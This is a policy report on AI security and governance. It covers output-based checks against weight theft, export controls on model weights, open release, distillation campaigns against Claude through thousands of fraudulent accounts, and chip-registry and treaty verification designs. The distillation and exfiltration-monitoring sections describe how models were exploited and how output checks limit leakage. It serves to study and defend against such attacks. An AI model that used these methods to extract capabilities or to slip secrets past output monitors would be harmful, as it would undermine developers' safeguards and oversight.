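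At 0.030 bits per token, stealing the second model, which has 30 billion weights, would still take about 8 trillion tokens at one byte per weight. Stealing a 256-bit decryption key would take about 8,500 tokens, or some 30 answers. Output checks therefore protect a large file much better than a small secret, and a developer that relies on encryption has to keep the key away from any server that sends output to customers. The 1% guarantee also depends on the prompts, model and software staying close to what they were when the developer calibrated the test, which will be hard for a busy provider to ensure.

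### RAND's five levels and what followed

Much of this work goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024 by RAND, the American research organisation. Its authors described 38 ways of stealing weights and set out five security levels, according to the attacker that a developer could probably stop:

1. amateurs
2. professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
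4. most standard operations by the leading state-level hacking organisations
5. most of those organisations' top-priority operations

RAND advised developers to gather their copies of model weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and to give fewer people access. In accounting terms, this means fewer items and fewer custodians. RAND also recommended confidential computing, although the technology was then less mature on AI chips.

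Developers have since published outlines of their security measures. OpenAI said in June 2024 that access to stored weights in its research infrastructure needs approval from more than one person, and that the research network blocks outgoing traffic except to listed destinations. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protection for its model Claude Opus 4, describing more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation and early limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. The standard it applied did not cover the most capable state attackers or sophisticated insiders, which puts it below RAND's upper levels. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommend RAND-style security levels for models that reach particular dangerous capabilities.

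These documents describe access control in some detail but hardly cover stocktaking. None gives the number of authorised copies or the results of a search for unauthorised ones. Publishing where the copies are stored would help thieves, but a developer could safely let an outside auditor compare its ledger with its storage and report how many entries did not match.

Rinberg and colleagues, who include an Anthropic employee, present their output checks as a step from the third level towards the fourth. This is evidence that developers are considering such checks, but it doesn't show that they have installed them.

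### The short life of 4E091

The US government briefly controlled exports of model weights under the Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The control, listed as 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, and BIS required a licence to send them anywhere in the world. It also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies had trained abroad on chips subject to US rules, since those chips depended on US technology.

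Companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 close allies and partners could have received the weights without a licence if they met security conditions, though not at sites in Macau or in countries under US arms embargoes. BIS would have refused licences for most other recipients by default. It said it was this strict because anyone can copy weights with basic computer equipment, and a terrorist group that obtained them once might keep the model's full capabilities permanently.

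BIS exempted published weights. Users could also train a published model further, with up to 2 × 10^25 operations or sometimes more, without bringing it under the control. BIS also exempted any closed model less capable than the best published one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal it. Each time somebody published a better model, some closed models would therefore have become exempt.

Its other boundary was a fixed number of training operations. BIS called training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, but said it would consider better measures if they became available. As training methods improve, a model can reach a given capability with fewer operations and so stay below the boundary.

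Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. The Commerce Department abandoned the rule that week, saying it would have stifled American innovation, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The number stayed on the list until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed it along with its claim over foreign-trained weights, as Holland & Knight report. No exporter had to apply for a licence during the 22 months it was listed. Applications would have given BIS its first official record of where American developers kept weights abroad and with whom. They would not have covered stolen copies or copies inside the United States.

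The government still restricted models without using 4E091. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring export licences before any foreign person could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that access to Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved US institutions. The restriction could work, and the government could largely lift it three weeks later, only because customers were using the models on servers that Anthropic controlled and did not hold the files themselves.

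### Should governments control weights?

The argument for controlling weights is strongest for a model that is well ahead of any public one. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with a biological weapon, but anyone who holds the weights can remove that training fairly easily. A developer that keeps the weights private can watch for misuse, close accounts and correct mistakes. BIS added that producing such weights takes thousands of advanced chips over several months, so a country that can neither buy the chips nor obtain the weights has no other easy way to get such a model.

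Opponents reply that control does little once a similar model is available elsewhere, and in 2026 similar models followed within months. National Law Review reports that US government evaluators put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, about eight months behind the frontier in May. In July they judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. On those figures, a control like 4E091 would usually have delayed a capability's spread by less than a year. That delay may be worth having if developers and governments use it to repair the software that the model could attack, but it achieves much less without such preparation.

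Controls can also drive customers away. According to ABC News, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the Diffusion Rule had signaled to 120 countries that they could not necessarily rely on the United States for AI. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, made a similar complaint about the June 2026 letter. A customer who downloads an open model doesn't have to worry about losing it, and Chinese developers publish many of the best open models.

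BIS set out the case for open release when it exempted published models. Small research groups can study an open model's safety and develop defences without asking its maker for permission. Small companies can adapt open models to uses that large developers neglect. BIS gave the example of language translation, where many of the leading applications were built on open models. Governments and independent researchers can also test the models. In January 2025 BIS judged that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now", partly because it knew of no open model trained with 10^26 operations.

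That judgement depended on how capable open models were at the time, and they have improved a great deal since. The benefits to researchers and small companies are as real as before, but they do not require developers to publish every model as soon as it is finished. Publication is permanent, so a developer has reason to wait until it has tested a model for dangerous abilities, or until others have published something equally capable and releasing another such model adds little risk.

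### Why nobody can recall a published file

In February 2023 Meta released the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted them on a public forum as a torrent, which lets everyone who downloads a file also supply it to others. Meta asked websites to remove copies and links, but people who already had the file kept it. Meta's list of approved researchers accurately recorded the first recipients, but after the leak it no longer showed who had the model.

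The numbers are now far larger. National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen family has passed a billion downloads and is the basis of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. That count includes repeat downloads and covers many models. Destroying 99.9% of a country's sarin would be a major success for disarmament. But if there were a billion separate copies of one model and a government erased 99.9% of them, a million would remain, and any one of those could be copied to replace the rest in an afternoon.

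A register of holders would not help much. The sites that host the file know some of their visitors' network addresses, but downloaders have no duty to report their copies, and nobody could verify that someone had deleted one. Governments can still ask hosting sites to take down a dangerous model, which makes it harder for casual users to find, and require cloud companies to refuse to run it. Serving a large model to millions of people takes thousands of chips, which are much easier to find than a file. Running it privately takes only one server, far below the US threshold for remote access, which begins at 95 servers.

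### Distillation: capability without the file

A model's abilities can also spread while every copy of its weights stays where it belongs. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Companies routinely use this technique to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but a competitor can do the same with answers it buys or obtains by deception. The student has different weights, so a hash or a comparison of weights will not connect it to the teacher.

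In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek the same month in a letter to a House committee, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Anthropic made a new accusation in June, this time against Alibaba, which Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes. Its September report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covered operations that it had disrupted since December 2025, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the figures for each company:

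| Announced in 2026 | Accused developer | Exchanges | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | weeks to months |
| February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | weeks to months |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million | weeks to months |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| September | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
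| September | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | June to July |

The two Alibaba figures overlap in time, so they should not be added. The totals rose steeply during the year, but some of the growth may reflect better detection, since Anthropic was also looking harder.

A limit on outgoing data does not prevent this. If Claude's answers to Alibaba averaged 1,000 tokens, or about 4 kilobytes, the 151 million exchanges contained some 600 gigabytes of text, comparable to a large weights file. This text left as ordinary answers to apparent customers. The Diffusion Rule had deliberately left this kind of access unrestricted, as the safer way to share the benefits of advanced models.

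The developer has a record of every exchange, which is more than it has after a theft by copying, but connecting the exchanges is difficult. Any business might send Anthropic's example prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts would be suspicious. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. At its peak, the Alibaba operation sent nearly 3 million requests a day from over 3,500 accounts, or about one per account every 100 seconds, day and night.

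Some of the traffic came from Moonshot's own customers. According to Infobae, the company secretly passed about 300,000 of their requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as its own model's. Such requests are hard to recognise because they are genuine questions.

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, payment patterns and account details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This evidence is fairly specific, but it comes from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and campaigns for tighter chip controls. The three companies had not replied to requests for comment when Fox News reported the accusations in *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Computer Weekly notes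 that American developers are also accused of training on other people's work without permission, which affects how much sympathy they deserve but not whether capabilities were transferred.

In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made broader claims, naming six Chinese developers and calling distillation the core of their strategy. But it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both came out later in 2025.

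Nobody has measured how much the student models gained. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely. The number of exchanges is a poor guide, since a thousand worked solutions to hard problems may improve a model more than a million routine replies. Distillation makes chip controls less effective but not pointless, because the student's developer still needs a capable base model and enough chips to train it.

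The three agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity, and comparing records across companies. Comparing records would help because a distiller can split its requests among several providers, just as a customer can split its chip rentals to get around chip rules. The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the answers less useful for training. That would be unfair to wrongly suspected customers, who would unknowingly be paying for worse answers. Providers can block distillation without altering answers. Anthropic's September report says Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, found its defences too strong, and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 instead.

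## Proposals for a chip registry, national and international

A developer who distils a rival's model still needs chips to train the new one, and a regulator can count chips much more reliably than copies of a file. Since 2022 researchers have proposed registries of AI chips for single countries, for groups of allies and for the whole world. Nobody has yet run such a registry, so the arguments for one rely on reasoning and on the record of older inventories.

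Cullen O'Keefe, who works on AI law, called in 2022 for stock-and-flow accounting, meaning records of how many chips each holder has and how many change hands. In 2023 *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a directory of chip owners. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) credits Fist and Grunewald with proposing, also in 2023, a registry in which holders would have to report possessing, transferring or retiring a chip. The 2024 Cambridge report on computing power made a similar proposal. The idea is now standard in proposals for verifying international AI agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight of them and found a register of chip locations in seven.

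### From six companies to a world treaty

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes that each advanced chip get a unique number and that companies report transfers to a registry set up by the United States and its allies. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin with. Companies would then keep a chain of custody, and inspectors would audit factories, suppliers and data centres at random. Eventually a country could import large quantities of chips only if an international agency had approved its AI safeguards.

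The six companies could supply a good count of new chips and of the largest stocks. But they do not include Supermicro or any distributor or reseller, and most known smuggling cases ran through such firms. The registry would record that a server had left Nvidia's direct customer, but not where it went after that.

Belfield expects random audits to be enough, because anyone planning a large training run has to divert a lot of chips. The sampling formula supports this for now. Suppose the registry lists 10 million chips and a diverter has taken 32,500 H100s, enough for 10^26 operations in 90 days. Inspectors who ask to see about 920 randomly chosen chips have a 95% chance of including at least one of the diverted chips. If training methods improve sixfold a year, 900 H100s will be enough for an equivalent run two years later, and the sample has to grow to about 33,000.

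*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, assumes a more determined opponent, a state that might spend billions of dollars on cheating. To back up the registry, Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors check a random sample of chips, with cameras and guarded exits to cover the time between visits. They rate both a registry of owners and locations and on-site chip counts as highly feasible within a year. They allow up to two years for guarded exits and two to four for timed location checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also considers a registry feasible in the near term. These are rough estimates, and Scher and Thiergart's assume strong political support. They are more plausible for building the database than for filling it with accurate entries.

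*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious scheme of two linked ledgers, meant to let governments halt dangerous training runs by restricting computing power. In the first, chip factories would report how many chips they make, of what kind and for whom. The second would track each finished chip by a cryptographic identifier and record its owner, location and declared purpose. Inspectors would check the entries against factory logs, customs papers and purchase records, and could arrive without warning. Customs officers would seize undeclared chips. The declared purpose would be the hardest entry to verify, because counting a chip does not reveal what it computes.

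The most detailed design is a draft treaty of November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that warns of human extinction from superhuman AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to the development of such AI. Among other things, the treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Its rules for chips are:

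- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared site that inspectors can visit.
- Within 120 days, each government submits a register of these clusters, with the location, type and number of the chips and their serial numbers where available. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
- Governments announce any transfer of chips at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Inspectors may watch the move.
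- Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until inspectors have supervised their destruction and a certificate records it.

These rules cover every term of the material balance, including the write-offs that US export rules do not cover. They are also very intrusive. A university with three eight-chip servers might have to move them to somebody else's building, though it could still own them and use them remotely. Few governments would accept that unless they shared the fear behind the treaty, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist today.

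Some proposals from 2026 involve steps that governments could take sooner. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends finding existing stockpiles now and limiting direct sales to small buyers, who would instead rent computing from large cloud companies. That would leave fewer chip holders to track, but it would make small firms and universities depend on the cloud companies.

Avellar and Grunewald make a narrower proposal for the United States. Because they consider it infeasible to follow every chip through every reseller, auditors would trace a random sample through contracts, waybills and warehouse records, mainly to confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers. They also note that BIS already requires data centres with a special pre-approved status to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Extending that duty to other data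 centres would be the quickest way to create a real register of holdings, because it needs neither a treaty nor new technology.

### One chip from packaging to scrap

None of these proposals follows a chip through its whole life step by step. The table combines their features with the checks described in earlier sections:

| Event | Record | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | The packaging firm registers a new chip number and the dies it used. | An inspector compares dies received with chips finished and dies scrapped. |
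| Assembly | The server maker links the chip's number to a server's number. | An inspector queries the chips in a sample of servers electronically. |
| Sale | Seller and buyer each report the chip's number. | The registry matches the two reports with each other and with the carrier's papers. |
| Installation | The data centre adds the building and rack. | An inspector visits, or the chip sends a signed reply within a time limit. |
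| Repair | The operator reports which chip came out and which went in. | The manufacturer confirms that it received the faulty one. |
| Resale | The holder gives notice, and the new holder accepts responsibility. | The regulator approves the buyer, and an inspector may watch the move. |
| Scrapping | A destruction certificate closes the entry. | An inspector identifies the chip and watches its destruction. |

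The registry can use an exact material balance at packaging. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 good dies for Nvidia's B200 chip, which uses two dies. If the firm registers 480 chips and can show 30 ruined dies, 10 dies are missing. But a registry that begins at packaging would miss dies like those Huawei allegedly obtained, so the draft treaty starts monitoring when factories make the dies and the memory.

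Matching the buyer's and seller's reports of a sale exposes a careless or dishonest party only if the other party is honest. This matching would probably have missed the alleged Super Micro scheme. The check at installation has to catch such a scheme, so it should involve the chip itself and not its label.

A dishonest holder has the best opportunities to divert chips during repair and scrapping. A dead chip usually cannot answer an electronic challenge as a working one can, so a holder could put a good chip's number on a broken one, hand over the broken one for destruction, and secretly sell the good one. The manufacturer might be able to identify the broken chip by examining the die, so the destruction certificate should depend on the manufacturer's finding as well as the inspector's. The draft treaty also bans salvaging parts without permission, which would close another route for hiding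 chips but hurt honest repair businesses.

### Chips already sold

Every material balance needs an opening stock, and no authority has one for AI chips. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the initial count may be quite difficult, because millions of chips are already in use and, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally.

Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners as a group and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown holders. Less is known about which buildings the chips are in. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the total, though Epoch AI did not try to cover small ones.

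The draft treaty would combine several sources of information. Holders would have to declare their clusters, and governments would compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers. Governments could buy chips, including broken ones at a lower price, from people who would rather not declare them. Police could pose as buyers on the black market. Sales records are the best of these sources because the seller made them before anyone had a reason to hide the chip, but they become less useful each time someone resells the chip.

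A registry could be worth the trouble even though chips age quickly and new ones will soon outnumber the old. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not from their share of the total. If the 3.4 million chips with smaller or unknown holders are about as powerful as H100s, 1% of them could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. Better training methods also keep old chips dangerous for longer. Belfield argues that countries cannot usefully stockpile chips because each generation is soon out of date. This is true for a country that wants to compete with the leading developers, but it should do little to reassure a regulator worried about one fixed capability.

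The timetable is also too optimistic. The treaty gives governments 120 days to find and register every cluster above the 16-chip limit, but the report's appendix allows 100 days for clusters of 100 chips and schedules clusters of 16 for the second year. The later date is more credible, so the register would be known to be incomplete for more than a year.

### Chips made outside the system

A registry of Western chips would not include those that Chinese companies design and make in China. Belfield thinks an international AI agency would more likely consist of US allies without China, given the two countries' rivalry, Chinese objections to export controls and American fears of espionage. Regulators could still use such a registry to discover that a server sold to Malaysia had gone missing, but they could not use it to count all the world's AI chips. Chinese chips would also become more attractive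 to buyers who wanted to avoid registration.

Scher and colleagues instead propose a treaty with China as a founding member. Inspectors would monitor Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Governments outside the treaty would normally be refused both chips and the machines to make them. This would solve the problem if China agreed, but China would have to open its chip industry to inspectors, including American ones, after years of US efforts to hold that industry back.

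Secret chip factories are a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody could secretly build a factory for leading AI chips, because such plants are too large and complex and depend on very few suppliers. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Secret factories will become a greater worry if developers learn to do dangerous work with simpler chips.

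### Undeclared data centres

Iraq's declared uranium was in order while its secret programme went on nearby, and a chip registry could likewise be accurate about declared chips while missing hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden computing power would be the first part of any agreement to fail, because sites become harder to find as the number of chips needed to matter falls.

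The difficulty depends on size. The times below are from Scher and colleagues, who assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed, and most of the outward signs are from Koopmanschap and Barten:

| H100s at the site | Time to perform 10^24 operations | Outward signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | A load of about 10 megawatts, with cooling towers or large water-cooled plant |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
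| 100 | 117 days | Ordinary air-conditioning on a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 2 years | Two servers |

A shipping container of 100 chips could therefore reach the draft treaty's limit for a banned training run in under four months, and it would look the same as any other air-conditioned container in satellite images. A program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the result has a sound physical explanation, since small buildings rarely have cooling towers and small chillers are common.

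Electricity records have the same problem. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, unlike an office, but so do aluminium smelters, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. The United States has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines, some using hundreds of megawatts. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every smelter to check that nobody has converted it into a data centre. Such visits might be practical for the largest loads, but 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts, as much as about 5,500 American homes, and a state could supply them from a military base.

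A cheat could also link several small sites. Scher and Thiergart imagine 20 sites with 5,000 chips each training one model together. This might cost 30% more than using a single large site, but a government could easily afford it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues, however, that linked sites are less efficient and so need more chips in total, which are hard to collect if a registry covers most of the world's stock. This is the best argument for tracking chips rather than looking for buildings, because a hidden site is dangerous only if someone can fill it with chips. Once every new chip is registered, inspectors mainly have to worry about old ones.

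Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of the records, which sets a rough limit on the size of a hidden cluster. That limit is far too high to be reassuring, since a million H100s could support about 30 simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a small secret site could also develop forbidden training methods undisturbed, because checks on how chips are used work only on monitored chips.

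Informants could reveal clusters that satellites cannot detect. The draft treaty would protect anyone who reports a concealed cluster and offer them and their family asylum. A large data centre needs builders, electricians and cooling engineers, any of whom might report it, but a cluster in a container needs very few people and so has few potential informants.

### Commercial secrets and spies

A registry would show who is buying chips, how many and where, which is valuable information to competitors. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. He suggests that inspectors visit only the largest clusters and look only at randomly chosen racks. Scher and colleagues would let international inspectors check only samples of sales records. These proposals address the concern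 about trade secrets reasonably well for a registry, since an inspector can count chips without learning what they compute, but less well for the full treaty, which also monitors what the chips are doing.

Spies would have an even stronger interest in a complete register, because it would show where a country's computing power is, possibly including machines that belong to its armed forces and intelligence services. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. But their draft treaty also requires its technical body to pass everything it receives to both the United States and China. Each government would get its main rival's register, and the draft describes it as an advantage that chips gathered in known places are easier to disable.

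Such openness has a precedent in the START I treaty of 1991, under which Washington and Moscow gave each other the coordinates of their strategic weapons. Scher and colleagues add that intelligence agencies probably know where the largest data centres are anyway, so a registry would reveal little new about them. It would reveal much more about small sites, which are also the easiest to steal from. Keeping serial numbers and addresses in national databases, and sharing only totals and sampled entries, could reduce the damage from a leak, but a foreign inspector could then no longer search the full list for a chip that appeared in two countries.

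### Who may inspect

BIS is the obvious inspector for a national registry in the United States, but it has too few staff to visit every chip holder. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit private auditors. No such system exists yet, and it would have to prevent auditors from going easy on the companies that pay them. Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose using certified private auditors for routine checks, under an international body modelled on the IAEA. Their proposal includes money and technical help for countries with weak regulators.

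Under the draft treaty, once the Executive Council approves an inspection of a suspected site that a country has not declared, the country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. That is long enough to load 100 chips, which fit in 13 servers, onto a truck, so officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave in the meantime. A country would have to accept at most 20 such inspections a year.

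The weak point is that the council could order an inspection only by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so as written, either government could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would be informative, as Megaspeed's was, and both countries would keep their own spies and satellites. But each country would most want to inspect the other's secret sites. A rule that let the requesting country proceed unless a large majority objected would be more useful, although the two governments might then refuse to sign.

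Belfield acknowledges that all this could take a long time. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but governments did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s.

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Belfield argues that chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear materials. He reports that each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Chips can also be counted exactly. He adds that the rules would affect very few products, because only about one in 400,000 chips is a leading AI chip.

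One objection to comparing AI chips with nuclear material is that far too many chips are in ordinary use. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who support the comparison, concede that factories make millions of chips a year and that the chips are easy to carry and have many civilian uses. The IAEA, by contrast, monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities. Scher and Thiergart note that chips lack distinctive physical traits and are hard to tell from other computers at a distance. Unlike uranium, chips also leave no traces that an inspector could find by wiping a wall.

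The civilian use of chips is a weaker objection than the number of holders, since most declared uranium is also for civilian use. Inspecting the five American companies that hold most of the world's AI computing power might resemble inspecting nuclear plants. The rest is spread among many smaller owners, some of whom bought their chips from resellers and may soon sell them again. For these owners, a closer precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sets thresholds for declarations and under which the trade figures reported by importing and exporting countries do not always match.
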